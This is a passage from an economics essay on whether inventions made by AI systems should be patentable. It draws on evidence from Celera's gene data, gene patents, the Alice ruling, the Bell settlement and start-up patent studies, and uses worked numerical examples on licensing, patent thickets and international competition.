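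A patent might lead the owner to disclose a process like that, but only if the owner could catch infringers. If the process leaves a trace in the finished battery, such as an unusual crystal size, the owner can buy a rival's battery and look for it, and a patent is worth having. If it leaves no trace, publishing the process in a patent gives rivals instructions they can follow undetected, and the owner will probably keep it secret whether a chemist or a machine invented it.

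## Whether patents would hold back later research

A published patent lets other researchers read about an invention, but its owner can still stop them from building on it. Suppose a firm patents a new battery material, and a rival then finds an electrolyte that makes the battery charge twice as fast. The rival can patent the electrolyte but cannot sell the better battery without a licence for the material. The economist Suzanne Scotchmer described this problem in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (1991). The licence fee rewards the first inventor but reduces what the next one earns from an improvement.

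Letting patent holders charge for later improvements gives firms a reason to do the original research. Suppose a new electrolyte is useless without a patented material. The firm that found the material might never have looked for it if it earned nothing from improvements. This reason for the charge is weaker if a machine found the material in an afternoon, although the firm may still need the money to pay for testing.

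### When firms fail to agree on a licence

Suppose the electrolyte costs $6 million to develop and would earn $10 million. The rival and the owner of the material have $4 million to share, so both should want a deal. But if the rival develops the electrolyte before it asks for a licence, it has already spent the $6 million, and the owner can hold out for half of the $10 million. The rival would then lose $1 million, and if it expects this, it will not start. If the two negotiate before development, the rival can still walk away, so the owner has to leave it enough to cover its costs. Scotchmer and Jerry Green showed in 1995 that firms that know each other's costs should always reach a deal beforehand, so the patent would not block the later research.

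Firms often negotiate licences too late. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) cites a finding that companies agreed only 23 per cent of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals before doing the research. Negotiations can also fail because the owner does not know the rival's costs. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the electrolyte costs $2 million to develop and a 30 per cent chance that it costs $6 million. A fee of just under $8 million would bring in about $5.6 million on average, while a fee that any rival could afford would bring in less than $4 million. The owner asks for the higher fee, and a rival whose costs are $6 million gives up. The rival also has to explain its idea to get a licence, and the owner might then develop the idea itself.

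Countries differ on how early a researcher needs the patent holder's permission. In Germany and Britain, experiments on a patented invention generally do not infringe the patent. The American exemption is much narrower, and in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) the Federal Circuit held that even a university's research could fall outside it. An AI system that only simulates a patented battery material probably does not infringe the patent until somebody makes the material.

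### Celera's genes

The race to sequence the human genome let Williams measure how much such restrictions matter. The public Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours of sequencing. Celera, a private company, published its own draft of the genome in 2001. It used contracts to control the genes it had sequenced until the public project had sequenced them too, which took until 2003. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research, but a company that wanted to sell a test based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, even though they knew the data would soon be free.

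Celera held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes in the study. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

Some of this gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes that doctors already knew to be important. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, in an order that seems unrelated to how much scientists had studied them before. Researchers were soon publishing about as much on one group as on the other, but they did not make up for the lost year, and they still knew of fewer links to traits for the genes released in 2003. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's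 restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

The total loss to science may have been smaller, because some researchers probably switched to other genes. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome. After the company was founded in 1998, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers thought competition was the reason. Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene sequences immediately, which would have rewarded the company without slowing other researchers.

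### Patents on genes

Celera relied on contracts, so its case does not show what a patent would have done. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) studied patents directly. Granted American patents claimed about 30 per cent of human genes. Laboratories used 13.6 per cent of the patented genes in diagnostic tests and 6.2 per cent of the others. Scientists had already been studying the patented genes more before anyone patented them, so this difference does not show that patents encouraged research.

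Sampat and Williams studied 1,545 gene patent applications filed between late 2000 and 2005. They compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones; the two groups had attracted similar interest beforehand. They also used differences in how readily examiners grant patents. Since the office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random within a field, an applicant's success depends partly on luck. With both methods, they found that patents had no important effect on the number of scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests, although the estimates based on examiners were less precise.

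Sampat and Williams think the difference from Celera comes from access to the data. Applicants had to publish their gene sequences in a standard format, and anyone could then study them whether or not the office granted the patent. Celera's data came with conditions, and one scientist was unsure whether she could share it with her graduate students. Licensing also seems to have worked reasonably well for the patented genes. The patent owners did very little of the later research, and there was relatively little litigation.

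Refusing patents could itself hold back later research. When the patent office rejected Celera's applications, the company relied on contracts instead, and these seem to have held back research more than patents would have. A firm that could not patent its machine's battery materials might likewise use contracts to control its database of test results. Refusing patents helps later researchers most with products that firms cannot keep secret, such as drugs.

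### Engineered mice and cancelled patents

Access also mattered for research on laboratory mice. DuPont held rights over several kinds of genetically engineered mice, including some bred to develop cancer, and set conditions on their use. Agreements with the National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 made it easier for academics to use the mice. Fiona Murray and colleagues compared citations to papers about these mice with citations to papers about mice the agreements did not affect. Williams reports that citations rose by 20 to 40 per cent and that researchers appear to have tried a wider range of experiments. Because the agreements loosened DuPont's conditions as well as its patent rights, the study cannot show how much a patent alone would have mattered.

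In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied patents that American judges had cancelled. The Federal Circuit assigns judges to cases at random, and some judges cancel patents more often than others, so whether a patent survived was partly a matter of luck. After a court cancelled a patent, later patents cited it about 50 per cent more often on average. The increase came in computers, electronics and medical instruments, with no clear effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms then did more work in the area.

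This pattern fits the theory of failed licences. Two large electronics companies can settle a dispute by licensing their patents to each other, but a small firm has little to offer in return. An electronic product may also need licences for hundreds of patents, whereas a drug usually depends on a few.

The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. Companies go to court over valuable patents, so an ordinary patent probably blocks less research than a litigated one. Inventors may also cite a patent more freely once they no longer fear being sued over it. Digitopoly's *Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), an economics blog post, notes that citations are only an intermediate step towards new products.

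The closest evidence on machine-made findings concerns AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions are free to use. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hill and Stein that found more basic research on proteins whose structures were previously unavailable, compared with those whose structures scientists already had. This shows that researchers use free machine-made findings, but not how much less research they would have done if DeepMind had charged for them.

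### Forty rounds of improvement

All the researchers in these studies were human, and most of their projects took years. If one round of improvement takes four years, a 20-year patent lasts for five rounds. If AI systems cut that to six months, the same patent lasts for 40 rounds. If a different firm patents the improvement from each round and the latest product uses all of them, its maker needs a licence from each of those firms. The table uses a 95 per cent chance of success for each negotiation.

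| Time for one round | Rounds in a 20-year patent | Chance of getting every licence | Rounds before an application becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | 77% | Less than 1 |
| 1 year | 20 | 36% | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 40 | 13% | 3 |

The last column reflects the 18 months that normally pass before a patent office publishes an application. With six-month rounds, a laboratory could build three improvements on an idea before it learned that someone else had claimed it.

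A small delay in each round also does more harm when there are more rounds. Suppose each round makes a battery 5 per cent better, and patents slow progress by a quarter, the middle of Williams's range for Celera. With four-year rounds, the battery after 20 years is about 6 per cent worse than without patents. With six-month rounds, it is about 39 per cent worse. This stretches Williams's estimate, because she measured the amount of research on particular genes, not the speed of a whole field.

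Research that requires long tests, such as work on drugs and batteries, will not speed up this much. Patents would therefore slow progress most in fields such as software, where firms also need them least to pay for development.

Many of the 40 patents may not matter in practice, because a new method often replaces an old one instead of adding to it. Refusing patents would remove the fees, but also the reward for each improvement. When firms take turns improving on each other's work, each one pays its predecessors and collects from its successors. If the payments roughly cancel out, patents mainly add the cost of negotiating. In a related argument about software, James Bessen and Eric Maskin said that a firm can gain from being copied if its rivals' improvements help it make better inventions.

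### Replacing an invention before it pays

Faster research also shortens the time in which an invention earns money before something better replaces it. Bazzichi and colleagues model how this affects a firm's choice of projects. In their model, a firm invents by combining existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields is more likely to fail but leads to bigger advances, which earn more until a rival's invention replaces them. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals invent faster.

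A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this can change a firm's choice. An ambitious project costs $8 million, has a 40 per cent chance of success and would earn $10 million a year. A modest one costs $2 million, has an 80 per cent chance and would earn $3 million a year. If inventions last five years before rivals replace them, the ambitious project has an expected profit of $12 million and the modest one $10 million. If they last only two years, the ambitious project's expected profit falls to zero and the modest one's to $2.8 million.

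In the model, firms may at first become more ambitious as AI takes over more research tasks, then turn to smaller improvements once it has taken over enough of them. Knowledge can keep growing because inventions come more often, but its growth may slow if firms move away too quickly from ideas far from existing knowledge. Under some conditions, firms choose less ambitious projects than would be best for society.

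If an invention would be out of date long before its 20-year patent expired, a patent on that invention alone would help the firm very little. A broader patent that also covered improvements would let the firm earn money for longer and might make the ambitious project worthwhile again. But it would do so by blocking later inventors, which would discourage research that builds on the first invention.

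The model is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence of how firms respond. Bazzichi and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues (2026), who found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 per cent. Many of these scientists do not depend on patents for their income, so the narrowing may have other causes, such as AI systems working best where data is plentiful.

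### Patent thickets

A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents with different owners that a firm must license to sell one product. Even if every owner is willing to license, the total price can be too high. The French economist Augustin Cournot worked out the underlying problem in 1838, and Carl Shapiro later applied it to patents.

Suppose a phone costs nothing to make, 100 million people would take one for free, and each dollar added to the price drives away a million of them. If one company owned all the patents, it would charge $50 and sell 50 million phones. If five companies each own an essential patent and set their royalties separately, each charges about $17, so the phone costs $83 and sells 17 million. With 40 owners, each charges $2.44, but the phone costs almost $98 and 2.4 million people buy it. Together the 40 owners earn about $240 million instead of $2.5 billion, because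 each ignores the sales that the others lose because of its royalty.

*AI-Generated Inventions* predicts that cheap invention will worsen patent thickets and attract firms that make no products and make their money by suing over patents. Two phone makers can usually settle a dispute by swapping licences, but a firm with no products doesn't need anyone else's patents. It can demand a payment just below the cost of going to court.

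Patent applications on gene fragments raised a similar worry in the 1990s, when firms often filed them without knowing what the genes did. Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that a company developing a new drug or test might need permission from the owners of many separate fragments. Sampat and Williams's finding that gene patents did little harm does not settle this question, because the applications they studied date from after November 2000, and the patent office seems to have become less willing to grant patents on fragments by then.

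### A queue of applications

The same applications also show how a sudden flood affects a patent office. Examining them would have taken one examiner 90 years and cost upwards of $20 million, but this was manageable, since 90 examiners could have finished in about a year. The commissioner, Bruce Lehman, considered making applicants search the prior art themselves or paying contractors to do it. The office then began requiring applicants to explain what the underlying gene did, and the Federal Circuit upheld this in 2005. A similar rule would probably do less to stop applications for machine-made inventions, because an AI system can suggest a plausible use for every molecule it designs. A stricter non-obviousness test would filter out more of them.

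An AI system could produce a much larger flood of applications. A firm whose agents drafted 1,000 applications a day would file 365,000 a year, about three quarters as many as all American innovators filed worldwide in 2025. The US patent office charges a large company about $2,000 per application in basic fees, so this would cost $730 million a year. Few firms would pay that for inventions of little value, so fees already offer some protection against the most extreme case. But if drafting becomes nearly free, many more inventions will be worth the $2,000 fee.

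Long patent queues hold back later research because, while applications wait, nobody knows which claims the office will allow. Suppose an office receives and examines 500,000 applications a year and has 800,000 waiting, so a new applicant waits about 19 months. If filings doubled to a million a year, the queue would reach 2.8 million after four years, and a new applicant would wait more than five and a half years. In a field where each round of improvement takes six months, rivals would go through 11 rounds without knowing whether they needed a licence.

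### What the filing figures show

Patent filings are growing, but the figures do not yet show a surge of machine-made inventions. Innovators filed a record 3.9 million applications worldwide in 2025, according to WIPO (2026), 6 per cent more than in 2024 and the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Growth in 2024 was 4.9 per cent, and WIPO's *Patents highlights* attributes most of that to applicants in China, India, South Korea and Japan.

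Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026) reports that innovators in China filed 1.9 million of the 2025 applications, compared with 489,766 from the United States. India's filings rose by 37.5 per cent to 105,163, and that rise made up roughly an eighth of the worldwide increase. International applications, which firms use to seek protection in several countries, grew by only 0.7 per cent to 275,900, according to *WIPO report on filings in 2025* (2026). Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from inventors seeking protection at home. If AI systems were producing many more inventions that were valuable worldwide, one would expect international applications to have grown faster.

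The number of AI patents is growing faster. Grants have passed 100,000, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), and Esfandiari's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports that filings on AI agents are accelerating. Brachmann's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026) reports that newly published inventions in generative AI increased more in 2024 and 2025 combined than in the entire previous decade.

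These numbers cover inventions about AI, such as a new way to train a model, whether a person or a machine conceived them. A can coating that an AI system invented would appear under chemistry or packaging, with no indication that a machine invented it.

The number of applications waiting for an examiner does not help much either. The US office had more than 800,000 in early 2025, but most firms were not yet using AI systems that could invent on their own, so the backlog mainly reflects human applicants and a shortage of examiners. If backlogs grow over the next few years, AI systems that help people write applications for their own ideas could be part of the cause.

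### Automated licences and examiners

Licensing delays may shrink if machines handle the licensing too. *AI-Generated Inventions* suggests that a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, could grant a licence whenever a user meets set conditions. The maker of the better electrolyte could then pay a posted price for the material before spending anything on development, and without revealing its idea. This would remove two of the obstacles Williams describes.

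But the owner would still have to choose a price without knowing its customers' costs. A fee of $8 million would stop the $6 million electrolyte project whether a lawyer or a program asked for it. Speed also doesn't help with the 40 royalties on the phone unless the owners agree to license their patents as a bundle. Such a patent pool could bring the price back to $50 and make all the owners better off. But getting every owner to join is difficult, because one who stays out can charge more while the others hold their prices down.

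Patent offices can also use AI to work faster. *AI-Generated Inventions* predicts that it will help most with searching the prior art and matching earlier documents to an applicant's claims. If AI tools let the office in the earlier example examine two million applications a year instead of 500,000, it could handle the million new ones each year and clear the queue of 2.8 million in about three years.

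The article gives reasons to doubt that patent offices will keep up. American law may require a person to give reasons for a decision, which limits how much time AI can save. An office would also need tools about as good as those of its most advanced applicants, and governments rarely buy technology that quickly. Offices could ask applicants to search the prior art themselves, but applicants have little reason to look hard for documents that would count against them. Sharing work between countries has had a small effect so far. In the 2021 financial year, about 6,000 of more than 650,000 American applications used the main programme for this. These doubts date from 2023, and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so the legal need for a human decision is probably the more lasting limit.

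### Inventing around a patent

AI may also make it easier to avoid a patent. If a packaging company patents its can coating, a rival could ask its own AI system for a different coating that works as well. This would cost perhaps another $500 and take a week of testing, much less time than arguing over a licence.

The rival may not always find a substitute. Nobody can invent an alternative to a particular human gene. A patent holder with a good AI system could also look for the obvious substitutes and patent those too. A drug company's rival might find another molecule in a day, but it would then need to run its own trials. In electronics, a design that avoids one of 40 patents may infringe another. Inventing around a patent is therefore easiest for inventions like the coating, which are cheap to find and test and do not depend on many others.

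When rivals can find a cheap substitute for a patented invention, the patent does less harm to later research, but it also earns its owner less. The owner of a patented coating, for example, cannot charge a rival much more for a licence than the rival would spend on avoiding the patent. If avoiding it takes $500 and a week's work, the patent will hardly slow anyone down, and it will do very little to pay for the machine that found the coating.

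## Who would control the capacity to make discoveries

One patent on a can coating does little to stop a rival with a good AI system, but a thousand related patents held by one firm might. Some critics therefore expect patents on machine-made inventions to concentrate research in a few companies. Supporters of patents predict the opposite, pointing out that the largest companies can profit from inventions without patents, so refusing to grant them would hurt start-ups most. Most of the evidence comes from software and telecommunications, and it doesn't fully support either prediction.

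### Large portfolios

Once an invention machine exists, its owner can get more patents for little more than the filing fees. *AI-Generated Inventions* predicts that owners could build vast patent portfolios and gain an advantage over rivals. *Artificial Inventorship* warns that dominant firms could claim whole fields in which they have no expertise, just by owning the machine. For example, an AI company that had never made a battery might own the patents on most of the promising electrolytes.

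The theory behind this worry comes from *A Theory of Patent Portfolios* (Choi and Gerlach, 2017), which models an industry with so many related patents that no firm can design a new product and be sure it infringes none of them. In the model, when one firm's portfolio grows, its rivals have less incentive to develop new products, and the firm's own incentive does not necessarily increase.

In a simple example with invented numbers, a battery maker could spend $6 million on a product that would earn $10 million. A competitor owns patents in the same area, each with a 1 per cent chance of covering some part of the product. If any of them does, the battery maker must give the competitor half of the $10 million.

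| Competitor's patents | Chance that at least one covers the product | Battery maker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | $3.5 million |
| 50 | 39% | $2.0 million |
| 100 | 63% | $0.8 million |
| 200 | 87% | −$0.3 million |

The project stops being worthwhile at 161 patents. The competitor could apply for that many for about $322,000 in basic fees, or about $2,000 each, without making a better battery itself.

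If the battery maker had a similar portfolio, it could threaten to sue in return. Choi and Gerlach find that firms do not sue each other when they do not compete too closely and their portfolios are either both weak or both strong and of similar size. A start-up with three patents cannot make that threat to a firm with 200. In the model, firms with larger portfolios also have more reason to buy further patents, even though consumers may be better off if a weaker firm buys them. So if an AI laboratory sold its machine's patents to the highest bidder, they might go to whichever company already had the most.

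The model assumes that firms infringe by accident. Such infringement may become less common if an AI system can check a new battery against 200 patents in an afternoon, unless a competitor has already used AI to patent the alternatives.

### Firms that can do without patents

The opposite prediction depends on who can earn money from an idea that nobody owns. Imagine a process that would save a packaging company $10 million. With patents, the company keeps the whole $10 million if its own machine finds the process, while a start-up that finds it might sell it for $5 million. Without patents, the company might still save $3 million before its rivals catch up. The start-up has to reveal the process to sell it, and might get $300,000 under a confidentiality agreement.

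Refusing patents costs both the packaging company and the start-up money, but the start-up loses a larger share of its income from each idea. If each has a machine that cost $100 million, the packaging company needs 10 such ideas to recover that cost with patents and 34 without them, while the start-up needs 20 with patents and 334 without. On this argument, start-ups with good machines would end up working for large companies or being bought by them.

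The size of the effect depends on the start-up's price without a patent, and the $300,000 is a guess. Better evidence comes from what happened to real start-ups that did or did not get a patent.

### What a first patent did for start-ups

*What is a Patent Worth?* (Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist, 2017) is the most detailed study. It used the patent office's internal records on 34,215 American start-ups that filed their first application from 2001 onward and received a final decision by the end of 2013. Start-ups that won patents might have done better anyway because they had better ideas, so the study relied on the chance of getting a lenient examiner, as the research on gene patents did. A start-up whose examiner was more lenient than three quarters of examiners was 11.8 percentage points more likely to get its patent than one whose examiner was stricter than three quarters.

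A first patent raised a start-up's employment growth by about 55 percentage points and its sales growth by about 80 percentage points over the next five years. For the average start-up, that meant 16 more employees and $10.6 million more in total sales. Start-ups that won a patent also later received 49 per cent more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Much of the benefit seems to have come through finance. Within three years, a patent raised a start-up's chance of getting venture capital by 47 per cent and its chance of getting a loan with the patent as security by 76 per cent. It more than doubled the odds of a stock market listing. The effect on venture capital was strongest for companies that had raised little or no venture capital before, had inexperienced founders, or were in places where it is harder to attract investors. A patent apparently reassures investors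 who know little about a company. In a later summary, however, Farre-Mensa and colleagues report that a second patent had no significant effect on a start-up's ability to raise venture capital.

The results were particularly strong in information technology, which is surprising because large firms in that industry say patents are among the least effective ways to protect their research. But a patent may get a small software company its first investor, even if a large one would hardly need it. A start-up would lose this help in the United States if it disclosed that its AI agents had conceived its product.

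The study probably overstates what start-ups would lose if nobody could patent machine-made inventions. It compares a company that got a patent with one that did not, while other companies competing for the same funding could still get them. If no start-up had a patent, investors would have to look at something else, such as test results or early customers. Some of the patent holders' growth may also have come at the expense of rivals. Patents could also lose their value as a signal, because an investor learns much less from a patent if an AI system drafts one every hour than if it cost a small company $20,000 and took several years of work.

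### When software patents became weaker

In 2014 the US Supreme Court weakened patents across a whole area of technology at once, which is closer to what refusing patents on machine-made inventions would do. It held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make the idea patentable. Examiners then rejected many applications for software and business methods, and many existing patents became hard to defend.

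*Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to estimate which existing patents the *Alice* ruling had put at risk. The researchers trained the model on applications that examiners had rejected because of *Alice* and on others they had granted. It classified 111,420 of 642,678 patents in the affected areas as ones that would probably fail in court. The researchers then compared listed companies that owned more of these patents with those that owned fewer, from 2011 to 2013 and from 2015 to 2017. They defined small companies as those with assets below their industry's median.

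The table gives the change for a company with substantially more exposure to the ruling (one standard deviation).

| Outcome | Small listed companies | Large listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | Down 68% | Down 51% |
| Research spending relative to sales | Up 93% | No significant change |
| Operating margin | Down 31 percentage points | No significant change |
| Market value relative to book value | Down 13% | No significant change |
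| Spending on companies that own patents, relative to sales | No significant change | Down 19% |
| New venture-backed rivals | Up 105% | A smaller rise |

Large companies benefited. Their sales grew slightly faster, and other companies accused them of infringement less often. They also spent less on buying companies with patents, perhaps because they could now copy the technology. That matters for AI start-ups because many of their founders and investors hope to sell to a larger company. Small companies' products became more like those of their rivals.

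Two results do not fit the prediction that refusing patents would leave research to the largest companies. Small companies did more research after the ruling, apparently to replace the advantage they had lost, and venture capitalists put more money into new companies in the affected markets. The ruling therefore seems to have hurt small companies that already had patents while making it easier for others to enter.

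Weaker patents can help newcomers even though a first patent helps a start-up raise money. A patent gives one start-up an advantage over others seeking the same investment, while weakening everyone's patents removes an obstacle for all newcomers. An AI laboratory that has spent $100 million on a machine is like the established small company, and a new firm that rents an AI system and builds on unpatented ideas is like the entrant.

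The size of these effects is uncertain. When Acikalin and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead of stock market value, the estimated rise in small companies' research spending shrank from 93 to 56 per cent, and the estimated drop in their margins from 31 to 19 points. They measured research spending against the previous year's sales, so weak sales could account for part of the rise. Around the day of the ruling, the shares of the most exposed companies fell by only about 0.8 per cent relative to the market. All the companies studied were listed, so even the small ones were much larger than a typical start-up.

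The ruling also covered areas where products are fairly cheap to develop, so the results may not apply to biotechnology start-ups, which have to pay for trials.

### Bell's free patents

An older example of a dominant company having to share its inventions is the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network and made much of its own equipment. In 1956, to settle an antitrust lawsuit that sought to break it up, the company agreed to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

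Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that the settlement increased innovation building on Bell's patents by 17 per cent, and that most of the increase came from young and small companies. They used similar patents owned by other companies to estimate what would have happened without the settlement. In the 2020 version, they added that the increase lasted only outside telecommunications.

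The likely reason is that Bell still controlled the telephone business. An electronics company could use Bell's patents to make something for its own customers, but a company with a better telephone switch had to sell it to Bell, which could buy from its own factory instead. The government broke up Bell in 1984. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, telecommunications patenting by American inventors then rose by 19 per cent, driven by companies with no connection to Bell.

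If this pattern holds for AI, leaving a machine's inventions unpatented would help newcomers most in markets that the machine's owner does not already control. Unpatented battery materials, for example, would do much more for a small company that makes hearing-aid batteries than for one trying to supply car makers tied by long contracts to a single large manufacturer.

The Bell settlement differs from refusing to grant patents in two ways. It covered patents that Bell already owned, so it does not show how much a company would invest if it expected never to own its discoveries. Bell had also already published its inventions, whereas a company that could not patent a factory process invented by its machine would probably keep the process secret.

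### Models and computing power

Patents may matter less to the control of research than access to the machines that do it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes an economy in which machines can do all human work with the formula

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is human labour and *M* is machines. Because *L* and *M* are added together, one can fully replace the other. In research, this would mean that a company with no chemists could match one with 100 if it could buy enough computing power. Skilled staff would no longer protect a small company from a rich one.

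Few companies can keep up with the rising cost of the most capable systems. Korinek reports that the computing power used to train leading models had doubled about every six months over the previous decade, and that spending on it had roughly tripled each year. In 2024 a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, though. According to figures Korinek cites, better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and chips double in efficiency about every two years. If both trends continued, the cost of training a system of fixed ability would fall by a factor of about 3.5 a year. A system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million to match a year later and a little over $2 million after three years.

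Patents could turn such a temporary lead into a long one. Suppose the owner of the $100 million machine patents 1,000 battery materials this year. Three years later, a start-up can build an equally good machine for $2 million, but the owner can stop it from selling those materials for another 17 years. This may be the best version of the argument that patents concentrate control. The argument is strongest for inventions that need little testing, because a start-up with a $2 million machine could not pay for drug trials even without patents.

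Refusing patents would not help a start-up that lacked access to a good model. An AI company does not have to sell its strongest system. OpenAI, for example, kept the model that wrote its mathematics manuscripts to itself. If a company used such a model to design batteries and sold its customers only an older one, it would find the best materials first, and it could profit by keeping them secret or selling them first. A government could follow the example of the 1956 settlement and require the company to sell access to everyone on the same terms. Regulators would then have to set a fair price and decide which customers were too dangerous to serve.

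Laboratories, trial volunteers and money would still be unevenly distributed if everyone had equal access to AI models. Some sciences depend on a few large facilities, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and AI systems would have to compete with everyone else for time on them. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which people and AI agents from different institutions negotiate for such resources, and warn that badly designed markets could leave research for the public good without funding. Even a well-designed market would tend to give the most laboratory time to whoever could pay for it.

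### A share of the customer's discoveries

An AI company can also gain control over discoveries by contract. As of 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left customers owning whatever the models produced for them, though a customer would still need a human inventor to get a patent. The terms also barred customers from using the models to build competing ones. A packaging company could use a rented model to invent coatings, but not to train a rival general-purpose model. This restriction protects the AI companies' position more directly than a patent on any coating would.

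Standard terms may not last for the most valuable research. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery, AI companies could use licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices based on results to share in the value created. She was predicting future business and did not claim rights to existing customers' discoveries.

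Drug companies already make such deals with firms that design molecules. Isomorphic Labs, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced two in January 2024. Eli Lilly agreed to pay it $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion if the research succeeded, and Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million and up to $1.2 billion. Both also promised royalties on sales. The upfront payments were about 3 per cent of the possible total, so Isomorphic will earn little of it unless the drugs work. However, Isomorphic does much of the design work itself, so it has a better claim to a share than a company that only rents out a model.

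The delivery algorithm described earlier shows why an AI company might want a share of its customers' profits. The algorithm's expected profit is $10 million with a patent and $1.5 million without one, so a 5 per cent share would be worth $500,000 if the algorithm were patented and $75,000 if it were not. Rivals that copy an unpatented algorithm pay the AI company nothing, because only the customer has signed the contract. An AI company that took shares would therefore have a strong interest in its customers being able to get patents.

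Giving an AI company a share of the profit can suit a start-up better than paying in advance, because the start-up owes nothing if the project fails. But profit shares can also stop worthwhile projects. A drug with an expected profit of $410 million before trial costs of $400 million is just worth testing. If an AI company takes 5 per cent of that profit, the expected return falls to about $390 million and the trials do not happen. Competition between AI companies should keep the shares down, since customers could switch to one that charged only a fee. If only one company had a model good enough for the work, it could ask for a much larger share.

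DuPont sought similar rights over products that researchers found with its engineered mice, and research on the mice increased once it loosened its conditions.

*Black Box Absorption* (2025) warns that a model's operator can absorb the ideas its users bring to it. An engineer who asks a chatbot to improve her design has to describe it, and she cannot check whether the operator learns from the conversation. The paper argues that this gives operators an advantage over individual creators that could undermine innovation, and proposes a standard called "idea safety", under which users could trace and control their contributions. It does not show how often absorption happens. Business contracts with AI companies usually rule out training on the customer's data by default, so the risk is probably greatest for people who use consumer versions, including many of the independent inventors whom patents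 are supposed to help.

### When one country refuses

A patent applies only in the country that grants it, but it covers sales of the invention there wherever the research took place. If the United States refuses to patent a machine-made drug, a company in Shanghai and a company in Boston both go without patent protection in the American market. Either company could get a patent on the drug in Germany if Germany allows one. Countries in the World Trade Organization generally have to treat foreign applicants no worse than their own.

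The earlier drug example shows how this affects investment. The drug's trials cost about $400 million and have a 15 per cent chance of success. Patents everywhere raise the profit from a successful drug from $1.5 billion to $4 billion. Suppose half of that extra $2.5 billion comes from the United States, roughly the country's former share of the industry's profits.

| Where the drug cannot get a patent | Profit if it succeeds | Expected profit | Worth testing? |
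|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $4 billion | $600 million | Yes |
| A country with 1% of the extra profit | $3.98 billion | $596 million | Yes |
| The United States | $2.75 billion | $413 million | Barely |
| The United States and countries with another 20% | $2.25 billion | $338 million | No |

Every company considering the drug has the same expected profit, wherever its laboratory is. If the United States refused to patent such drugs, research on them would therefore fall worldwide, but companies would have little reason to move their laboratories abroad. A small country can refuse patents with almost no effect on research and get cheaper copies while larger countries pay for the trials. If many countries did this, the drug would not get tested.

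A country that grants patents may mostly attract foreign applicants. A study by the economist Josh Lerner of patent law in 60 countries over 150 years, cited by Acikalin and colleagues, found that when a country strengthened protection, its own inventors patented less and foreign inventors patented more. Countries often changed their patent laws at the same time as they opened up to trade, which may account for some of the difference.

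Research might still move for other reasons. A patent on a research tool, such as a machine-designed enzyme for editing genes, restricts the laboratories that use it in the country that granted the patent, so refusing such patents would make a country a cheaper place to do research. But refusing them could also drive start-ups away, because a young company usually sells at home first and depends on local investors. An American start-up with no American patent may have no useful patent to show them, even if it could get one in Switzerland.

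### The claim about China

Americans who want stronger patents often say that weaker ones would help China. Quinn (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Runs Through the Patent System* that the United States cannot treat patent policy as an afterthought if it wants to lead in AI. Abbott made a similar argument from international competition.

China does not currently offer such patents either, because its patent office also requires a human inventor. According to PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026), the offices of China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe receive about 85 per cent of the world's patent applications. None of the five accepts an AI system as an inventor.

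If China started granting these patents, American companies could apply for them too. A Boston company could patent a battery material its machine invented and keep the profits from sales in China, if Chinese courts enforced the patent fairly. Some foreign companies doubt that they would. The change would mainly help Chinese start-ups, which would gain protection in the market where they sell most and could use it to raise money at home.

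A stronger argument for allowing these patents is that, if nobody can own a battery material invented by a machine, most of the profit goes to whoever can make it cheaply and in large quantities. China makes most of the world's batteries, so Chinese manufacturers could use an American company's material in batteries they sell in the United States without paying the company. An American patent would let the company block those sales or charge for them, but it would need patents in Europe and China to do the same there.
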